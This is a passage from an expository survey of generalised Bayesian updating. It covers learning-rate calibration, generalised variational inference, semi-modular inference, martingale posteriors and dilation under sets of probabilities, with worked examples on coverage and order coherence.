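Lyddon and colleagues' method made the analyst more confident when she should have been less confident. One likely reason is that the formula adds up information across coefficients, so the most precisely estimated ones dominate. All the methods did reasonably well when the misspecification was milder. Syring and Martin's algorithm did well on coverage, as expected, because it targets coverage. The comparison measured coverage and estimation error but did not measure prediction, which SafeBayes is meant to improve.

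No learning rate helps when beliefs centre on the wrong value. Wu and Martin also estimated the smallest improvement on a diagnostic measure at which patients tend to report feeling better. With a badly wrong logistic model, the coverage of all four methods fell from above 70% with 100 patients to between 23% and 29% with 400, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

They then dropped the model and used a loss of 1 for each patient whose report the cutoff predicts wrongly. In the same setting, Syring and Martin's algorithm set η to 0.23 and gave 96% coverage, while SafeBayes set it to 0.97 and gave 62%. The learning rate could correct the posterior's spread only after the loss function had corrected its target.

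### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly made calibration faster or shown where it fails. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) makes bootstrap calibration more efficient by randomly weighting the original observations instead of resampling data sets. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) derives an explicit formula for the learning rate. The formula tends to reduce undercoverage, and for an important choice of weights its rate is never larger than that of Lyddon and colleagues.

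*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calibrates intervals meant to contain a stated share of a population. The analyst can choose η to get the right coverage for the population's quantiles, or to make the interval contain that share with a stated probability. These are separate targets for the same data, so η depends on the question as well as the population.

*Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) tested the effect of errors in η by multiplying a calibrated rate by factors from 0.25 to 4. Smaller rates gave needlessly wide intervals, and larger ones gave substantial undercoverage. In the one-mean example, multiplying the correct rate by 4 lowers coverage from 95% to 67%. The paper also notes that bootstrap calibration can fail, and it offers a method with no learning rate.

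An earlier proposal, *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023), constructs a loss for which η = 1 gives correct coverage in large samples. In the example with two means, dividing each squared distance by its population's variance would achieve this. But the analyst must estimate those variances, so the losses from old observations change when new ones arrive, and order coherence fails again.

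Other researchers have tried to choose η with more familiar Bayesian tools. Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed a posterior predictive check, which compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard linear model with normal noise, the p-value from this check cannot be used to distinguish learning rates at any sample size. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats η as an unknown to infer. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments are a reason for caution about any such approach that relies on the usual Bayesian score.

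### What each choice costs

| Choice of η | What the analyst gains | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Order coherence | Any adjustment to how variable the data are |
| Holmes and Walker | The expected information per observation that a true model would give | Reliable coverage, and losses that are not log-likelihoods |
| Lyddon and colleagues | Total information that matches the bootstrap in large samples, in any units | Coverage for individual parameters |
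| Syring and Martin | Approximately correct coverage for one chosen region | Coverage for other regions and levels, and computing time |
| SafeBayes | Protection against mixtures of bad predictors | Reliable coverage, and a rate that ignores the order of the data |

The methods in the last four rows also give up order coherence. If the analyst trusts her model, she should use η = 1, since a gambler can beat her if she uses any other rate. An estimated rate approaches 1 when the model is true, but it is seldom exactly 1 in a finite sample.

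The conflict with order coherence is less serious when the estimated rate changes little as the sample grows. In Wu and Martin's regression problem, Syring and Martin's algorithm chose 0.54, 0.53 and 0.53 for samples of 100, 200 and 400, so an analyst who fixed her rate after the first 100 observations would have lost little. For the patients' cutoff, the rate fell from 0.41 to 0.31 to 0.23. No fixed rate would have been right at all three sample sizes, so she would have had to choose between order coherence and correct coverage.

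## Updating frameworks that change the coherence requirement

When an analyst estimates her learning rate from the data, her updates lose order coherence as a side effect. Other statisticians have changed the coherence requirement deliberately, because they distrust the prior or part of the model, or don't want to state a single prior.

### Generalised variational inference

Bissiri and colleagues choose the new belief distribution that minimises expected loss plus a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the prior. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, keep the minimisation but let the analyst choose all three of its parts:

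- a loss, which defines the quantity she wants to know
- a divergence, which sets the penalty for moving away from the prior
- a family of distributions, from which the answer must come.

Exact posteriors for large models are often infeasible to compute, so analysts commonly use variational inference, which reduces computation by searching only a convenient family of distributions, such as independent normals.

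Order coherence can fail if the analyst changes the divergence, since Kullback–Leibler is the only order-coherent g-divergence. It can also fail if she keeps Kullback–Leibler but restricts the family of distributions she can use. Suppose she allows only independent normal distributions for the unknown differences between two parcels' actual and labelled weights. Her prior gives each difference mean 0 and variance 1. She weighs the parcels together and finds an excess of 1 kg, then weighs the first alone and finds an excess of 2 kg. Each weighing has an error variance of 1.

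| Update | Expected excess, first parcel | Expected excess, second parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Both weighings at once | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Joint weighing, then single | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Single weighing, then joint | 1.00 | 0.00 |

After the joint weighing, an exact Bayesian knows that if the first parcel is heavier than expected, the second is probably lighter. An agent limited to independent distributions can't represent this, so in the third row she doesn't lower her estimate for the second parcel when the first turns out to be heavy.

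Knoblauch and colleagues accept such failures, arguing that order coherence is desirable only for someone who has a prior worth taking seriously and unlimited computing power. Their main example is a neural network, whose weights have no meaning an expert could have opinions about. Analysts usually give each weight an independent standard normal prior, although they know that the best values in one layer depend on those in the next. An analyst who doesn't believe her prior has little reason to let it constrain every later update.

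They go on to treat violating coherence as the same thing as dropping these two assumptions, which is too strong. Westerhout and Nguyen (2026), in *Exact Solutions to Unrestricted Generalized Variational Inference Problems*, derive explicit formulas for many divergences when the family is unrestricted. For one large class, the Bregman divergences, the formula is

g(new probability) = g(old probability) − (loss + constant)/α,

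where g is an increasing function and α is the weight on the penalty. Losses add up on this scale, so the update is order coherent as long as no probability reaches zero. For example, half the squared distance between the old and new probabilities gives g(p) = p. In the earlier median example, with a prior of 1/3 on each of 0, 1 and 2 and α = 10, observations of 0 and 1 lead to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in one step or two. An analyst can therefore give up the Kullback–Leibler penalty and keep order coherence, although a loss large enough to push a probability to zero can break it.

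Knoblauch and colleagues give up coherence to protect against a bad prior. Suppose the observer of the earlier coin gives hypothesis A a prior of 0.001 and then sees four 1s. Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 0.048. If she reverses the arguments of the Kullback–Leibler penalty, it rises to 0.745. The larger increase helps if she picked 0.001 carelessly. But if one coin in a thousand really is of type A, only 4.8% of the coins that land four 1s are of that type, and she will lose about 70 cents on average on each $1 ticket she buys at her new price of 74.5 cents.

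They tested different penalties on regression problems, using neural networks with one layer of 50 units. For each data set they made 50 random splits, trained on 90% of the data and predicted the other 10%. The penalties came from a family with a setting α, distinct from the weight above, for which α = 1 is Kullback–Leibler. Values above 1 penalise departures from the prior less, and they improved both the probability forecasts and the average errors. Performance got worse again when α was too large, and α = 0.5 gave the worst results. But α = 0.5 had worked well with a bad prior in a simulation with 50 observations, so the best setting depends on the problem. They say they have only rules of thumb for choosing it. The networks were also trained on all their data at once, so the experiment does not measure how much order incoherence harms predictions when data arrive in batches.

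The choice of divergence penalty matters less with enough data because, under mild conditions, beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting parameter whatever the divergence. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) studies how fast this happens when the prior is wrong. *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule* (2022) is the journal version of the original proposal and keeps its motivation.

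### Semi-modular inference

Sometimes an analyst trusts one part of her model and doubts another. Geoff Nicholls and three co-authors give a simple example in *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference*. The analyst wants to estimate a quantity φ and has 25 unbiased readings with standard deviation 2. She also has 50 readings with standard deviation 1, but these contain an unknown constant bias θ. She has no opinion about φ, and her prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.33. The true values are φ = 0 and θ = 1, so her prior puts the bias much too close to zero.

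Bayes' rule combines all 75 readings, which pulls the analyst's estimate of φ towards 1. A cut analysis, like the earlier one for cervical cancer, estimates φ from the trusted readings alone and uses the doubtful ones only to estimate θ given φ. Semi-modular inference lies between the two. In one version, the analyst treats each doubtful reading as having extra noise with standard deviation δ when she learns about φ, but not when she learns about θ given φ. Bayes' rule corresponds to δ = 0, and the cut analysis is the limit as δ grows. In the simulated data, δ ≈ 3.5 gave the best forecasts of new readings.

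The table is for the case where the trusted readings average 0 and the doubtful ones average 1. The last column is the squared distance between φ and a random draw from her beliefs, averaged over repeated samples.

| Analysis | Belief about φ | Expected bias | Average squared error for φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.55 ± 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Semi-modular, δ = 3.5 | 0.30 ± 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
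| Cut | 0.00 ± 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

The cut analysis is an exponential update whose loss is the usual negative log-likelihood plus a correction, log p(Y | φ), where Y stands for the doubtful readings. The analyst calculates p(Y | φ) by averaging the likelihood of Y over her current beliefs about θ. The correction cancels the effect Y would have had on her beliefs about φ. Because the correction depends on her current beliefs, the loss is not additive.

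As in the cancer example, the losses still add up if the analyst calculates each batch's loss with the beliefs she holds when it arrives. Nicholls and his co-authors call this weaker condition prequential additivity. The cut analysis satisfies this because of the chain rule of probability:

log p(Y₁, Y₂ | φ) = log p(Y₁ | φ) + log p(Y₂ | φ, Y₁).

The last term averages over her beliefs about θ after the first batch, which are the beliefs she holds when the second arrives. Partial cuts also satisfy the condition, so they are order coherent.

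The analyst keeps order coherence but no longer conditions on everything she has observed. If she offered bets at the prices implied by her full model, the Lewis–Teller bookmaker could exploit her. Her defence is that she doesn't believe the doubtful part of that model.

In this example she could also have doubted her prior. For φ, the semi-modular result with δ = 3.5 is identical to ordinary Bayesian updating with the bias's standard deviation raised from 0.33 to about 0.6. A standard deviation of 1 gives an average squared error of 0.28, the same as in the table. The method is more useful when nobody can say what is wrong with the doubtful part. In another simulation, the analyst fitted a straight line to data that followed a curve. As the curve became more pronounced, the semi-modular estimate moved from matching Bayes' rule to matching the cut analysis, so that it matched whichever was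 better.

Nicholls and his co-authors admit that the argument feels circular, because the definition of prequential additivity already refers to an updating rule. In practice they also find the loss by working backwards from the belief distribution they want. The choice of δ depends on the analyst's purpose. In their study of papillomavirus and cervical cancer, Bayes' rule gave the best forecasts of cancer cases, while the cut analysis gave the best forecasts of infections. An analyst who chooses δ from the data and revises it as more data arrive loses order coherence.

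### Martingale posteriors

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2023, do without both prior and likelihood. They argue that a person is uncertain about a parameter only because she has not seen the whole population. If she had every observation, she could simply calculate the median, or whatever else she wanted. So she supplies a rule for predicting the next observation from the earlier ones, and proceeds as follows:

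1. Draw the next observation at random from her prediction.
2. Add it to the data, update the prediction and draw again, until the simulated population is very large.
3. Calculate the quantity of interest from the observed and simulated data together.
4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the answers as her belief distribution.

A theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949 implies that the procedure returns the usual Bayesian posterior if the predictions come from a prior and a likelihood. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a standard normal prior for the mean. The exact posterior has mean 1.84 and variance 1/11, and simulating 1,000 further observations gave almost the same distribution.

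An analyst who has no model could predict that the next observation will equal one of the earlier ones, each with equal probability. This choice gives the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981 and which *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) identifies as the starting point for the general method. For the five incomes in the earlier example, it gives these probabilities for the town's median:

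| Median income | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

The answer doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, and the analyst has no learning rate to choose. But a gambler can still beat her. She gives probability 14/16, or 87.5%, to the claim that the median lies between the second-smallest and second-largest incomes, endpoints included. The true probability is 62.5%, as in the earlier bet on five incomes. A gambler who sells her a $1 ticket on the claim at her price gains 25 cents a round on average, compared with about 37 cents against the loss-based update in dollars. The gap shrinks as the sample grows.

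Fong and colleagues replace the requirements on beliefs with one on predictions. The analyst's current estimate must equal the expected value of her next one, calculated from her own forecasts. Suppose she has seen seven 1s and three 0s. She adds one imaginary toss of each kind, so she gives the next toss a probability of 8/12, or 2/3, of landing 1. Her forecast will then move to 9/13 after a 1 or 8/13 after a 0, and 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3. This martingale property, which they call a predictive coherency condition, ensures that the simulated estimates converge. It resembles Cripps's requirement, but Cripps applied his to rules for updating on known likelihoods.

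The martingale condition allows predictions that no exchangeable model could produce. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.5 that a toss will be 1, moves her forecast halfway towards the first result, and then moves it a quarter of the way towards the second. Her forecasts form a martingale, but she ends at 0.5625 after a 1 then a 0, and at 0.4375 after a 0 then a 1. A Bayesian who thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant would give the same forecast in both cases. The condition also does not require her to learn anything. She would satisfy it by always predicting 1 with probability 0.5, and after a thousand 1s in a row she would still be sure that future tosses will average 0.5.

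In return for these weaker guarantees, the analyst doesn't have to state opinions about parameters that may have no meaning outside the model. She can use any good forecasting method that meets the condition and run the simulations in parallel. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026), which applies the idea to data consisting of directions, lists extensions from 2025 and 2026 to quantile regression, time series, mixtures of distributions and parametric models. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* explores predictions that don't satisfy the martingale condition.

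### Sets of probabilities and dilation

In Peter Walley's theory, a person has a buying price for each bet and a selling price that may be higher. Pelessoni and Vicig (2016), in *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions*, explain that her buying prices are coherent if she can't be certain to lose money by buying finitely many bets and selling at most one, all at those prices. If she would pay 30 cents for one ticket and 40 cents for another, her buying price for the pair must be at least 70 cents for these prices to be coherent.

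Coherence of this kind determines her prices for called-off bets. Take the coin observer whose prior for A ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and let c be her buying price for a $1 ticket on A that stands only if the coin lands 1. The lowest expected value of buying at c, over all her priors, must be zero. The lowest value comes from the prior of 0.4, so

0.4 × 0.8 × (1 − c) − 0.6 × 0.3 × c = 0,

which gives c = 0.64. This matches the earlier answer from Walley's generalised Bayes rule, which conditions every distribution in her set and takes the lowest result. Pelessoni and Vicig prove that the rule still holds under a much weaker test of consistency, which combines no more than two bets at a time.

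Conditioning every member can make her opinions vaguer whatever she observes. Suppose she is about to toss a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of landing heads, p, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A ticket pays $1 if the two coins match. Before the tosses, its probability of paying is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 1/2 for every p, so she would buy it for less than 50 cents and sell it for more. She then sees how the fair coin lands, but not the other.

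| Fair coin | Probability that the coins match | Buys below | Sells above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet seen | 0.5 | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Heads | p, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 cents | 90 cents |
| Tails | 1 − p, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 cents | 90 cents |

Statisticians call this dilation. Each distribution in the set still gives a match an average probability of 0.5 across the two results. For p = 0.9, the probability of a match becomes 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. The lower limit of 0.1 comes from p = 0.1 after heads and from p = 0.9 after tails, so no single distribution in her set averages to it. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives a more extreme version, in which 1/2 widens to the whole range from 0 to 1 after either result.

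Dilation conflicts with dynamic consistency. Before the tosses, she prefers the ticket to 45 cents. After she sees the fair coin, she no longer does, whichever way it lands. Under Walley's theory she does not prefer the 45 cents either, because she would sell the ticket only for more than 90 cents, so no bookmaker can force a loss on her.

She is worse off if she ranks options by their lowest expected value, as some decision theories recommend. She then buys the ticket for 45 cents before the toss, values it at 10 cents afterwards, and accepts an offer of 20 cents, so she loses 25 cents whatever happens. She would also pay not to see the fair coin even though the information is free, which someone with a single prior who conditions never has a reason to do. Conditioning every member of the set is therefore safe from sure loss only if the person may decline to choose between options she can't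 compare.

Some researchers have looked for other rules. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) objects to dilation because a person is sure to lose knowledge as she learns, but it finds the opposite effect, where the interval narrows whatever she observes, no less troubling. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) treats dilation as a reason to explore rules that have this opposite effect. *Calculating Uncertainty Intervals From Conditional Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) studies a method that gives each event a graded scale of possibility instead of an interval. Another option, dropping the distributions that predicted the data badly, would not help with the two coins, because every distribution in the set gave the fair coin the same chance of heads.

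How much she can learn also depends on how wide her set of priors is. If her prior for hypothesis A ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, seeing seven 1s and three 0s narrows the range to between 0.937 and 0.971. If her prior ranges over every value strictly between 0 and 1, so does her posterior, however many tosses she sees.
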